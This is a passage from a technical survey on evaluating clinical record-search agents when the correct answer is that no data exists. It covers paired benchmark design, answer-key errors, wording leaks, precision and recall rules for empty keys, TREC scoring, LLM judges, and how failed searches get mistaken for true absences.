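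For each patient, the software combines each of four states of the main claim with each of four states of a second claim, and produces every chart with and without a distracting extra record. The resulting 7,200 charts, 32 per patient, yield 18,000 tasks in 900 families. The tasks have little variety for their number, since they use only 698 distinct questions from 18 templates, and the rules cover three types of record: diagnoses, vaccinations and observations such as laboratory results.

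The method can also work on real charts, within limits. Cuturrufo and colleagues built families from the records of 74 MIMIC patients, using questions about laboratory results and procedures. They had to leave out diagnoses because the source records lacked the verification status that their rule uses. Editing a real chart also makes it partly artificial, and the edited record may conflict with the rest of the patient's history. For example, a note may still mention a vaccination that now counts as not done.

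### Checking that an empty result is a real absence

An empty result alone doesn't show that no record matches, because a query with the wrong code, table or date can also return nothing. Such faults can be common even in widely used benchmarks. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined two general SQL benchmarks. An AI agent flagged suspicious questions and queries, and SQL experts made the final decisions. The study found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public queries. One query, for a question about the weather near a certain point, had the latitude and longitude in the wrong order. A search in the wrong place may return no data, and the answer key would then wrongly record that nothing matches.

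These rates do not apply directly to clinical benchmarks, partly because Jin and Zhu also counted ambiguous questions as errors. But BIRD's builders had used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, so even a careful process does not guarantee correct annotations. After experts corrected a sample of 100 questions, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, and its rank rose from seventh to first among 16 systems.

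One safeguard against faulty queries is to show that a nearly identical query returns a result. A paired design does this automatically. In EHR-RobustGym, the Clean query must return an answer, so the Noise query is unlikely to fail because of a wrong table or a broken link between tables, though the one condition that changed could still contain an error. A builder who reruns existing questions, as in FHIR-AgentBench, can run each template for many patients and inspect any template that never returns a result. Counting the rows at each stage of the search, as described above, then shows where the matches disappear.

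People still have to check whether the query means the same as the question. Qiao and colleagues had two reviewers with experience in health data and SQL examine 344 of the 1,008 test pairs. They chose pairs in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both failed on the same question. For each pair, the reviewers saw the questions, the queries, the results and the supporting records. They accepted a pair only if:

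- both questions were clear and the queries matched their meaning;
- the records supported the Clean answer;
- the records showed why the Noise question had no answer, for which an empty or NULL result alone was not enough;
- the two questions differed only in the intended condition.

The reviewers judged 317 of the 344 pairs valid (92%). The other 27 had substantive problems, which Qiao and colleagues corrected before rerunning the affected tests. The two reviewers agreed on 338 pairs before discussing their differences. This agreement is high, but both saw the reference answer before judging it, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

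The 8% error rate applies only to the sample, which consists of pairs on which two strong models failed. A wrong answer key is one reason a good model might appear to fail, so the error rate among the remaining 664 pairs could well be lower. Choosing pairs this way can also miss wrong empty answers. If the reference query and both models make the same mistake and find nothing, the models pass and no reviewer sees the pair. A builder should therefore also review a random sample of empty-answer questions on which the models were scored correct.

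PatientFlowSynth's value lies in comparing charts, so checking each task separately is not enough. The basic test, replay, reruns a task's search program on its chart and confirms the stored label. Suppose three charts in a family have the same question about the last completed visit, but an error has changed the wording for the fourth. Each task can still be correct by itself, so replay finds nothing wrong. But the comparison is unfair, since an agent might do worse on the fourth chart only because of the wording.

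Cuturrufo and colleagues tested this by inserting faults into the wording of questions, the identifiers of important records, or records unrelated to the claim. Replay accepted all 1,536 chart variants in the test. Checks that compare the members of each family with one another then rejected all 192 faulty families and accepted all 192 valid ones. The test shows that the family checks detect the kinds of fault the researchers inserted, but not how common such faults are in practice or whether the checks would detect other kinds.

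Neither test can show that the labels make clinical sense. To check this, Cuturrufo and colleagues asked two further clinicians to label 24 charts without seeing the answer key. One agreed with the key on all 24 charts and the other on 22, and both agreed with it on all nine cases of insufficient evidence. This agreement is encouraging, but the clinicians had received the benchmark's definitions and examples, and 24 selected cases are few for a set of 18,000 tasks.

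### Wording that gives the answer away

Even a correct question is a poor test if an agent can guess from its wording that it has no answer. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Detecting Unanswerable Questions in EHRSQL*, found this problem in the benchmark's unanswerable questions. They compared the words and short phrases in the 362 unanswerable and 760 answerable questions of the validation set, which developers use to tune their systems. "Department" appeared 39 times in unanswerable questions and once in answerable ones. "Appointment" appeared 25 times and "phone" 21 times, all in unanswerable questions. The six words most strongly associated with unanswerable questions appeared in them almost 150 times in total.

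The database has no phone numbers or appointments, so mentioning either one reveals that a question is unanswerable. The way the questions were gathered made this problem worse, because the hospital staff in the EHRSQL poll were told to avoid questions that the system could not answer. Lee and colleagues explain in their overview of the 2024 competition that the unanswerable questions were the ones staff submitted by mistake, which limited their variety.

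Yang and colleagues then measured how much a system could gain from these phrases. Their system translated questions into SQL and declined a question when the model's confidence in its query was low. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of attempted questions answered correctly with the share of answerable questions answered correctly. On the hidden test set, the confidence filter alone gave an F1 of 22.3 out of 100. When the system also rejected questions containing telltale phrases from the validation set, F1 rose to 93.2. The phrase filter alone scored only 5.8, because it had to reach 99% precision on the validation set and could do so only by declining most questions. The high score required both filters, but most of the improvement came from a word list that involves no understanding of the question.

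To fix this, Yang and colleagues divided the old validation set into a new validation set of 558 questions and a new test set of 564. They put most questions with telltale phrases into the test set so that developers could not learn the phrases during validation. The phrase filter then raised F1 only from 60.0 to 62.1. In a random division of the same size, it raised F1 from 44.3 to 62.9, so set size does not explain the smaller gain. But the fix is fragile, because with looser settings, which left more of the telltale questions in the validation set, the filter again raised F1 from 16.0 to 86.5.

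The new division also hides the phrases without removing them. A developer who knows that the database has no phone numbers can still make a system reject every question with the word "phone". This is partly legitimate, because recognizing that a database does not cover a topic is part of the task. It becomes a problem when the test contains no answerable questions with similar words, because a system that rejects every question mentioning a department then scores as well as one that correctly identifies what the database holds. Yang and colleagues suggest writing such answerable questions and counting phrases before releasing a data set. For the 2024 competition, Lee and colleagues instead added harder unanswerable questions to the validation and test sets, such as ones that refer to columns the database does not have.

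Empty-answer questions are less exposed to this problem because they use topics that the database covers, but their conditions can still hint at the answer. A question about a patient's ninth hospital stay is more likely to have an empty answer than one about the first. Pairing reduces this risk because the two questions share almost all their words. Qiao and colleagues also rewrote both questions together and used automatic checks to reject wording that leaked the answer. They compared the vocabulary of Clean and Noise questions too, but caution that this does not prove there are no leaks. The comparison left out numbers, which are often what differs within a pair.

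In PatientFlowSynth, all four states in a family share the same question, so its wording cannot reveal which state applies. Any clue would have to be in the chart, such as a recognizable trace left by the edits.

A builder can test for such clues by training a simple classifier to predict from the question text alone whether the answer is empty. With paired questions, the classifier should be right about half the time on pairs it did not see in training. On FHIR-AgentBench, a classifier would be right about 76% of the time by always predicting that an answer exists. If the classifier does much better than the relevant baseline, the builder should find out which words or templates it relies on, and either rewrite those questions or add similar ones with the opposite answer.

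## Scoring retrieval when there is nothing to retrieve

FHIR-AgentBench scores an agent's search separately from its reply, which helps a builder see whether a wrong answer came from missing records or from misreading the right ones. The search gets two scores. Retrieval precision is the share of fetched records that the agent needed, and retrieval recall is the share of needed records that it fetched. If *R* is the set of records that the answer key lists for a question, and *F* is the set that the agent fetched, then:

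- precision = |R ∩ F| / |F|
- recall = |R ∩ F| / |R|

The bars stand for the number of records in a set, and R ∩ F is the set of records in both R and F. An agent that fetches 50 Observations, including the two it needs, has a precision of 2/50 = 0.04 and a recall of 2/2 = 1.

For an empty-answer question, the answer key lists no records, so recall is 0/0 whatever the agent retrieves. If the agent retrieves nothing, precision is also 0/0. Because 0/0 is undefined, a benchmark needs a rule for scoring these cases.

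### The rule in FHIR-AgentBench

Lee and colleagues state a rule for each case. If the key and the fetch are both empty, precision and recall are both 1. If only the key is empty, precision is 0 and the question doesn't count towards average recall. If only the fetch is empty, recall is 0 and the question doesn't count towards average precision. Four invented questions show how this works:

| Question | Records needed | Records fetched | Precision | Recall |
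|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was the last potassium test? | 1 | 5, including the one needed | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Which vaccines has the patient had? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| When was the last phosphate test? | 0 | 5 | 0 | Left out |
| How many insulin doses did the patient get? | 2 | 0 | Left out | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0.40** | **0.67** |

Each average covers three questions, but not the same three.

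Lee and colleagues give full marks when the retrieved and reference sets are both empty, because they take this to mean that the agent correctly found that no record matches. But an agent that misspells a code or never searches also retrieves nothing, and gets the same perfect scores.

The rule also penalizes some correct searches. Suppose the agent's tool can only fetch all of a patient's Observations at once. The agent must then read all five to confirm that none is a phosphate test, and its precision is 0. On the vaccine question, the same agent gets a perfect score because the patient has no Immunization resources. The two searches are equally good, and their scores differ only because of how FHIR sorts records into types.

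Leaving failed searches out of average precision causes a different problem, because an agent can raise its average by fetching nothing when it is unsure. On FHIR-AgentBench, a program that never searches would have a recall of 0.24 but a precision of 1.00, since only the empty-answer questions would count toward precision. Something similar may have affected real results. Llama-3.3 writing its own FHIR queries had the highest precision of any combination of model and design that Lee and colleagues report, at 0.58, but also the lowest recall, at 0.40. They observed that agents writing their own queries often made them too narrow and missed the data. Whenever such a query returned nothing, the question dropped out of the precision average.

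### How much of the average comes from empty questions

The best agent in the original tests had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.68. Verily explains precision as the percentage of retrieved resources that were "actually required to answer the question", so a reader would assume that about a third of what this agent fetched was useful. A breakdown by the type of record needed gives a very different picture:

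| Records the question needs | Precision of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Conditions (diagnoses) | 0.84 |
| Encounters | 0.30 |
| Medications and prescriptions | 0.13 |
| Observations | 0.02 |
| None (empty key) | 1.00 |

Observations are the largest group, and the agent needed only about one in 40 of the observations it fetched. The overall figure is much higher, mainly because every question with an empty answer counts as 1.

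The precision on the remaining questions, *p*, can be estimated from the published averages. If 24% of the questions have a precision of 1, then:

0.351 = 0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × p, so p ≈ 0.15

Lee and colleagues do not report this figure, which is a rough calculation and probably a little too high. Average precision leaves out questions for which the agent needed records but fetched none, so empty-answer questions make up more than 24% of those that count. At 26%, *p* falls to 0.12. Average precision on questions that need records was therefore about 0.12 to 0.15, and empty-answer questions account for more than two thirds of the published 0.35. They raise recall by a smaller amount, since the best agent's recall would be roughly 0.6 without them instead of 0.68.

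### Perfect scores that the stated rule does not explain

Lee and colleagues report a precision and recall of exactly 1.0000 on the empty-answer questions for all five agent designs. This is odd because, under the stated rule, a precision of 1 on these questions requires the agent to fetch nothing, which means that no design fetched a single record for any of them.

That is hard to believe, because four of the five designs use a retriever tool that fetches every resource of a given type for a patient, or a single resource if the agent already has its identifier. An agent looking for a phosphate test would get all of the patient's Observations, even if none is a phosphate test. The very low precision on questions about Observations shows that these agents did fetch in bulk.

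The perfect scores also count toward the overall averages. Answer correctness is a fraction of the questions in each group, so the group sizes can be calculated from the published decimals. There are 701 questions with an empty key and 2,230 without one. For the agent that used the retriever once and then answered, the groups' recall figures combine to the published overall recall of 0.5786 only if all 701 empty-key questions score 1. If the agent had retrieved something for each of them, the stated rule would exclude them all, and recall would be 0.45.

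The simplest explanation is that the scoring program gives 1 whenever the key is empty, whatever the agent fetched. The program might instead remove some fetched records before scoring, although it evidently didn't do so for Observations. The paper leaves this unclear, but Lee and colleagues have released their evaluation code. Anyone who wants to reuse the metric or compare a new agent with the published results should check which rule the code applies.

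If the best agent fetched at least one record for every empty-answer question, its overall precision under the stated rule would be about 0.1 instead of 0.35. That difference of about 0.25 is larger than the spread across the five designs in the main comparison, whose precision ranged from 0.33 to 0.46.

### How TREC scored days with nothing to report

Search researchers had already faced this problem at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Lin, Roegiest and colleagues, 2016) describes a test in which systems monitored Twitter for ten days and sent relevant tweets to users' phones. Each system could send up to ten tweets per topic per day. On a "silent day", no tweet was relevant to the topic, so the correct response was to send nothing.

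The main score, expected gain, resembles precision. A highly relevant tweet earns 1, a relevant one 0.5, and an irrelevant or repeated one 0. The score for a topic on a given day is the average over the tweets sent, so it is 0/0 if the system sends none. The organizers calculated two versions in 2016, which treat silent days in opposite ways, and Lin, Mohammed and colleagues (2017), in *Overview of the TREC 2017 Real-Time Summarization Track*, added a third:

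| Version | Score on a silent day if the system sends nothing | Score on a silent day if it sends *n* tweets | Total for a system that never sends anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| EG-1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2339 (2016) |
| EG-0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EG-p | 1 | 1 − n/10 | 0.1765 (2017) |

A system that sends nothing scores 0 in all three versions on days with relevant tweets, so its total under EG-1 is the share of silent days. That share was 23%, close to the share of empty-answer questions in FHIR-AgentBench. This scoring is stricter than FHIR-AgentBench's precision rule, which never penalizes a system for doing nothing.

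Even so, only 16 of the 41 runs submitted in 2016 had a higher EG-1 than the empty run. The best run scored 0.2698 on EG-1 and 0.0483 on EG-0. The difference, about four fifths of its EG-1, came from sending nothing on silent days. The ranking by EG-0 was very different. The run with the highest EG-0 sent 2,236 tweets, five times as many as the run with the highest EG-1, and came 36th on EG-1.

By 2017, the organizers considered EG-0 flawed because sending more tweets on a silent day never lowers the score. They also disliked that EG-1 penalizes one unnecessary tweet as heavily as ten. EG-p, which deducts a tenth of a point per tweet, became the main score. The run with the highest EG-p was only 11th on EG-1, so the change affected which run came first. Far more runs beat the empty run that year, 38 of 41 on EG-p and 32 on EG-1. One likely reason is that the organizers had removed topics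 with fewer than ten relevant judgments, which would have reduced the number of silent days.

The organizers also tried a score that adds up the gains and subtracts a penalty for each irrelevant tweet. This score is always defined because it involves no division. However, a system that sends nothing scores 0, and every submitted run in both years scored below 0 at all three penalty settings.

The TREC versions do not apply directly to a search of patient records. A tweet sent to a user's phone is the system's final output, so the system should send nothing on a day with no relevant tweets, and each unnecessary tweet interrupts the user. The records an agent fetches are an intermediate step that the clinician may never see, and an agent that fetches nothing may not have searched at all. Rewarding silence therefore makes more sense for the reply than for the search.

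Fetching too much is a problem because irrelevant records take up space in the text the model has to read. Lee and colleagues found that agents answered more questions correctly when precision was higher, even among questions with perfect recall. But if that comparison included the empty-answer questions, they would all be in the highest precision group, and the effect of precision would be mixed up with how well each agent handles questions that no record matches.

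### Choosing a rule

The table below applies five rules to the four invented questions. The last column gives the precision and recall that a program that never searches would get on FHIR-AgentBench's mix of questions.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Program that never searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIR-AgentBench's stated rule | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 and 0.24 |
| Both scores are 1 whenever the key is empty | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1.00 and 0.24 |
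| Leave out empty-answer questions | 0.20 | 0.50 | Undefined and 0 |
| Add up the records for all questions before dividing | 0.10 | 0.33 | Undefined and 0 |
| Leave out empty-answer questions, and count precision as 0 if the agent fetches nothing | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 and 0 |

Adding up the records across all questions before calculating the ratios avoids most undefined ratios and counts unnecessary records on empty-answer questions against the agent. The TREC organizers did this for the judgments that users made on their phones, because some topics had too few judgments for a meaningful score of their own. But with this method, questions that need many records dominate the result. In FHIR-AgentBench, 80% of the questions need two resources or fewer, while one needs 2,257 and would outweigh more than a thousand of those questions combined.

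The last rule in the table is the best default for a benchmark of patient records. It gives equal weight to every question that needs records, scores every agent on the same questions, and gives no credit for failing to search. Its precision score is a little harsh on an agent that fetches nothing, since that agent has fetched no wrong records. A builder can make up for this by also reporting how often the agent fetched nothing when it needed records.

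The results should report the empty-answer questions on a separate line, with their number, the share for which the agent fetched nothing, and the typical number of records fetched for the rest. These figures describe what the agent did without judging whether it fetched too many or too few records. The quality of the search depends on whether it covered the places where a matching record would have been. Precision and recall cannot measure this when the key lists no records, but the builder can check it directly if the key includes a search scope, as suggested earlier.

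If a benchmark does publish a combined average, it should list the empty run in the results table alongside the real systems, as the TREC organizers did. Readers will find a precision of 0.35 much less impressive if they can see that a program scores 1.00 without searching.

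## Judging whether a reply says that nothing was found

Agents reply in their own words, so a benchmark needs a way to decide whether a reply matches an empty answer key. In the error examples that Lee and colleagues published, agents reported absence as "0", "No result found" and "Cannot determine / No", which both declines to answer and answers "no".

Suppose a patient has no phosphate test on file. The table shows which of five replies should pass for three questions about it.

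| Reply | How many phosphate tests did the patient have? | When was the last phosphate test? | Did the patient have any phosphate test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0" | Pass | Fail | Pass only if the instructions define 0 as "no" |
| "No" | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "None recorded" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "I cannot find this" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "I cannot answer" | Fail | Fail | Fail |

"None recorded" is the best reply to all three questions because it claims only what the record shows. "I cannot find this" is vaguer, but its wording is acceptable because it reports that a search found nothing. Whether the search was good enough needs a separate check. "I cannot answer" reports no finding. The agent may have hit a broken tool, or wrongly concluded that the database has no laboratory data. Knorr and colleagues apply a similar standard, rewarding an agent on empty-answer questions only for "a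 negative or zero answer".

The verdict on a bare "No" to the first two questions is the most debatable. The answer probably means "none", but an agent that misread the question as yes/no would reply the same way. A builder could reasonably accept it.

### Fixed codes and phrase lists

The simplest method is to tell the agent exactly what to write when it finds nothing. Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, tested language models on long documents and told them to write "unanswerable" if the document did not contain the answer. For yes/no questions, the options were "yes", "no" and "unanswerable". A program can check for a fixed reply like this reliably, but the reply can be ambiguous when the question is about a patient record. If the patient has no phosphate test, both "no" and "unanswerable" are defensible replies to the third question above. A single fixed reply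 also does not show why the agent has no answer, but a builder can define a separate one for each reason.

Offering a code can also change the behavior that the benchmark is meant to measure. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave general-knowledge questions to 12 versions of small open models and told them to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right. On average, the models abstained on 20% of the questions, and on 91% when Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". With that line, raising the required probability from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the code affected abstention far more than the required probability did. The effect may be smaller in larger models, but a score obtained with a code is still hard to compare with one obtained without it.

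Judging replies with a phrase list leaves the agent free to choose its words. Buchmann and colleagues also searched every reply for set phrases such as "I don't know", "not available" and "I cannot answer", and for "not" combined with verbs such as "mention", "state" and "specify", with or without an adverb like "explicitly". If a reply contained any of these, they counted the whole reply as "unanswerable".

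This made sense for documents, where the usual problem is that the text does not mention something, but it works badly for patient records. Of the five replies in the table, the list matches only "I cannot answer", which should fail on all three questions. It can also cause an answer to be counted as an abstention. "The patient received 10 units of insulin, route not specified" contains "not specified", so a fabricated dose would count as a correct report of absence.

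A longer list would catch more wordings, but rules of this kind tend to be less accurate than a language model. Moon compared both with human labels on 240 replies, each of which was correct, wrong or an abstention. The language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies, compared with 83.8% for a rule that matched known answers and looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence. Two of the study's hypothesis tests had different results under the rule.

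### Language models and people as judges

FHIR-AgentBench uses an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a free-text reply matches the answer key. Lee and colleagues checked 500 verdicts of their judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, by hand. They agreed with 160 of its 169 "wrong" verdicts and 323 of its 331 "right" verdicts, or 97% overall. Knorr and colleagues used a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on the same benchmark. Its verdicts matched a physician's on 96.2% of 424 replies.

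Neither team gives a separate figure for empty-answer questions, where agreement could be much lower. Knorr and colleagues' 424 questions include 110 with an empty key, and the judge and the physician disagreed on about 16 replies. Agreement on the empty-answer questions could therefore be anywhere from 85%, if all 16 disagreements were on those questions, to 100%, if none were. For Lee and colleagues, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 86%, assuming that 24% of their sample had an empty key. That assumption is uncertain because the sample was probably not selected at random from the published results. The judge marked 66% of the sample right, while no agent in their tests got more than half of the questions right.

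Sixteen wrong verdicts in the same direction would change a score on all 424 questions by less than 4 percentage points, but a score on the 110 questions with empty answers by almost 15. A judge that accepts "I cannot answer" makes an agent look better at recognizing missing data than it is, while one that rejects "I could not find any" because the answer key lists 0 makes it look worse.

Studies that tested judges specifically on abstention found varying accuracy. The judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of questions that models should often decline, was right on 88% of a hand-labeled sample. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports 96.3% for its judge on 300 replies, each labeled by five people. But those people followed guidelines that matched the judge's instructions, so the high agreement shows that the judge applied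 the rule consistently. It doesn't show whether the rule is a good one for patient records.

Detailed instructions probably help the judge. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of when agents should refrain from acting, gives its judge separate criteria for each of eight situations. Only an explicit refusal or a request for clarification counts as abstention, so an agent that stops halfway fails. For tasks that change data, a program also checks what the agent did. In half of the task pairs, however, the agent only has to report information, and the judge alone decides the result. Questions about patient records are of this kind.

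Researchers measure the other methods against human coding, but people are inconsistent too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ten clinicians judged whether an automatic reviewer's warnings about clinical notes were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Coders who see only the reply and the key also cannot recognize a failed search.

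### Why judges overlook what is missing

Fox and colleagues' own study concerns AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. A common quality check is an LLM judge that compares the note with the transcript. To test such judges, the researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy omits a fact that the transcript establishes, and in the other 202 it adds or alters one. Omissions were hard to build because clinical notes repeat facts. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, a panel of models confirmed success in only 71 of 126 attempts.

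They tested eight judge designs, which combined three choices:

- whether the judge checks only that the transcript supports the note, or also that nothing important is missing;
- whether it replies yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10;
- whether it judges the note once or eight times.

The main measure is how often the judge rated the flawed note below the matching correct note, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Fox and colleagues explain that omissions, unlike false statements, leave no text for the judge to compare with the transcript.

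In practice a judge evaluates one note without its paired version, so it matters how many flawed notes and how many correct notes it flags. The table compares two of the eight designs with the two methods that worked better.

| Judge | Added or altered content (0.5 = guessing) | Omissions (0.5 = guessing) | Notes with an omission that it flags | Correct notes that it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
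| Best scoring design | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes/no design | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate check of each fact | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists the facts first | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Rewording the instructions, combining several votes and optimizing the prompt automatically mostly made the judges flag more or fewer notes of both kinds. Two methods fixed this by changing the task. In the first, the separate check, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A judge then decides whether the note contains each fact, and the method flags the note if a critical fact is missing. The second method puts both steps into one prompt and gives the model more room to reason.

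A judge does better on omissions when it gives a separate verdict on each fact than when it only has the list of facts in its prompt. On a smaller set of 151 pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. Adding the list to its prompt raised the score to 0.63, and separate verdicts raised it to 0.79.

The better method still misses almost two thirds of the notes with an omission. Checking each fact also made the judge worse at detecting added or altered content, so the method needs a second judge for those errors. The flag rates did not carry over to 261 notes from commercial scribes, where the separate check flagged 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier review had found no fault. Fox and colleagues repeated two designs with a Gemini model and found the same gap between added content and omissions, but most of the results come from one family of GPT models. The researchers work for a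 company that sells evaluation tools, though they have released their prompts and most of their data.

### What this means for "no data" replies

The notes in this study contain no structured EHR fields, and Fox and colleagues did not test replies to questions, so applying their findings to empty answers is an inference. Much of the weakness probably does not apply there. A judge that compares "No phosphate test was found" with an empty key is checking a statement that appears in the reply. It doesn't have to find a gap itself, because the key already shows that the record holds no match.

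The weakness is more likely to matter when a reply leaves out something it should contain, such as the entry for a vaccine that was not given, or a test on file without a result. A judge asked only whether such a reply is correct may well accept it. The same can happen when the agent answers one part of a two-part question and doesn't mention the other.

The repair is easy to apply here because the builder already has the list of facts. Instead of asking for one overall verdict, the judge's instructions can turn the key into separate yes/no checks:

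- Does the reply state that no matching record was found?
- Does it give a specific value, date or count as the answer?
- Does it mention the incomplete or contradicting entry listed in the key?
- Does it claim that the event never happened?
- Does it report that the search failed?

A program can then apply the builder's rules to the five results. These results also show why a reply failed, which a single verdict does not.

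### Validating a judge on empty questions

A builder can check a judge in five steps:

1. Write down which replies pass for each type of question, as in the table at the start of this section.
2. Collect replies to empty-answer questions from several agents, because each agent tends to repeat its own phrases. Add invented replies for rare cases, such as "0" for a date.
3. Have two people label the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts or the names of the agents, and settle their disagreements.
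4. Run the judge and report two error rates: the share of acceptable replies that it rejects and the share of unacceptable replies that it accepts.
5. Repeat the check after any change to the judge, its instructions or the way agents are told to reply.

The sample has to be fairly large, because a judge that makes no mistakes on *n* replies could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is 3% for 100 replies and 1% for 300. Each of the two error rates needs its own sample of this size.

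The two rates also allow a correction of the final score. If the judge passes a share *p* of an agent's replies, wrongly accepts a share *a* of the unacceptable ones and wrongly rejects a share *r* of the acceptable ones, then:

true share of acceptable replies = (p − a) / (1 − a − r)

Suppose a judge accepts 15% of unacceptable replies, rejects 3% of acceptable ones, and passes 30% of a weak agent's replies. The corrected score is (0.30 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15 − 0.03) = 0.15/0.82, or about 18%, so the judge's errors raised the agent's score by almost two thirds.

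## Telling a true absence from a failed search

Lee and colleagues published step-by-step accounts of several cases on FHIR-AgentBench in which an agent wrongly reported that no record existed. These cases show how easily a failed search is mistaken for a true absence.

The ostomy error mentioned earlier began when the agent retrieved the wrong type of resource. An ostomy is a surgical opening through which waste leaves the body, and the question was how often a patient had ostomy output since December 3, 2133. The agent fetched the patient's 98 Procedure resources, perhaps because creating an ostomy is an operation. It wrote Python code to count the ones named "Ostomy (output)", found none, and answered 0. But ostomy output is a measurement, so all 68 entries were Observations.

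In another case, the agent searched the right type of resource with the wrong code. The question was when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 that day. The agent searched for 9279-1, the code for respiratory rate in LOINC, an international vocabulary for tests and measurements, but the MIMIC data use a local code, 220210. The search returned nothing, and the agent reported that no such observation existed, although the record included a rate of 21 at 2 a.m.

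The third agent retrieved the right records but misread them. It had to count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, during the last hospital visit. It retrieved all 77 prescriptions, but its code looked for the drug's name inside each one, while the names were stored in separate Medication resources that the prescriptions linked to. The agent answered 0, but the correct answer was 1.

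If these patients had really had no ostomy output, no low respiratory rate and no famotidine, the same searches would have produced the same replies, and the benchmark would have marked all three correct.

### Why searches fail without an error message

Lee and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers were false reports that no record existed. Links to drug names were clearly a common obstacle, since their best agent retrieved only a fifth of the medication records it needed. Knorr and colleagues trained an agent on the benchmark and found that it still did not follow these links reliably.

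Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *ART*, saw the same kind of error on MedAgentBench, where agents reported "no recent potassium level found" although the record held valid results. They suspected faulty date filters or incomplete queries. On 200 retrieval questions of their own, GPT-4o-mini initially answered 42.5% correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 54.5%. Both reached 100% after the researchers added an instruction to sort results by date, so a benchmark score can evidently depend on one line of search instructions. However, the initial errors included wrong values as well as false reports of absence, and both models date from 2024.

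Tools often report success even when a search has failed. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial data services that agents use as tools. One service found 28,417 people when the search term for their rank was "vp" and none when it was "vice_president", and it reported success both times. The researchers then gave 12 language models ordinary tasks with such services. When a tool's description gave only examples of the accepted terms, the models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. In full runs with such a failure, the models told the user in 41% of cases that nothing existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. They noticed the problem in 12% of cases and never repaired it.

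When Li and colleagues put the full list of accepted terms into the machine-readable part of the tool's description, the error disappeared in all 89 attempts. They tested business services, which they reached through their own employer's gateway. But the missed respiratory rate is the same kind of error, so a search tool that lists the local codes would probably prevent it.

Wording can have the same effect as a wrong code. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes an agent that searched a clinical trial registry for "FDAAA 801 violations" and found nothing, because the registry's own term is "FDAAA 801". On another registry, an agent misjudged whether its results were complete because they came in several pages. According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), many tools return only a first page or a capped list, with no note of what was left out.

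A builder should also rule out faults in the benchmark's own server before blaming an agent. *The Atoms of the Score* (2026) compares programs that calculate quality measures from FHIR data. One program had stored the links between records in a temporary form that matched nothing, so it returned 0 for a query on inpatient stays, while another found 1,628. No language model was involved, but any agent using those links would also have found nothing.

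### Accepting NULL only with evidence

One way to separate these cases is to record the outcome of every search. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposal for business software, gives each required piece of evidence one of four statuses: resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. An agent may not turn an empty match or an error into a zero by default. This prevents a server timeout from being recorded as "no data", but it would not have caught any of the three errors above, because no search in them broke down. The proposal leaves the system's designers to decide, based on what the source covers, when an empty match counts as a real negative.

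EHR-RobustGym therefore also examines where the agent looked, and counts a NULL only if the agent's tool calls show which requirement the record fails to meet. Qiao and colleagues accept an empty result if the query covered the right patient, period and type of record. They also accept a complete list of events that doesn't include the one in the question, such as the second heart test in the earlier example.

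A failed query does not show that a record is absent, and neither does an empty result from the wrong scope or a preview that cuts off part of the data. Results that the agent computed but never printed do not count, because it never saw them. A good explanation in the final reply cannot make up for missing evidence, and an agent that makes no tool calls fails automatically. The language model GPT-5.2 applies these rules and must cite the tool calls that support its verdict.

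This requirement changes the results a great deal. The table shows how three of the models did on the 1,008 unsupported questions. The figures for Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-14B are averages over the three levels of missing data.

| Model | Replied NULL | Share of those NULLs with sufficient evidence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.6% | 35.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.9% | 8.5% | 5.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37.4% | 99.2% | 37.1% |

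A benchmark that only compared replies with the answer key would rank GPT-4.1 far above Kimi-K2.5. Requiring evidence puts Kimi-K2.5 ahead, because evidence supports nearly all of its NULLs. GPT-4.1 gave about 525 replies that matched the key without establishing that anything was missing.

Not all of these 525 were failed searches. Some agents may have looked in the right place but printed too little, and half of the questions concern groups of patients, where the agent also has to show that too few patients qualify. The verdicts also depend on an LLM judge. Still, a clinician would want this rule, since a NULL without a proper search behind it is a guess.

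### The complete-search certificate

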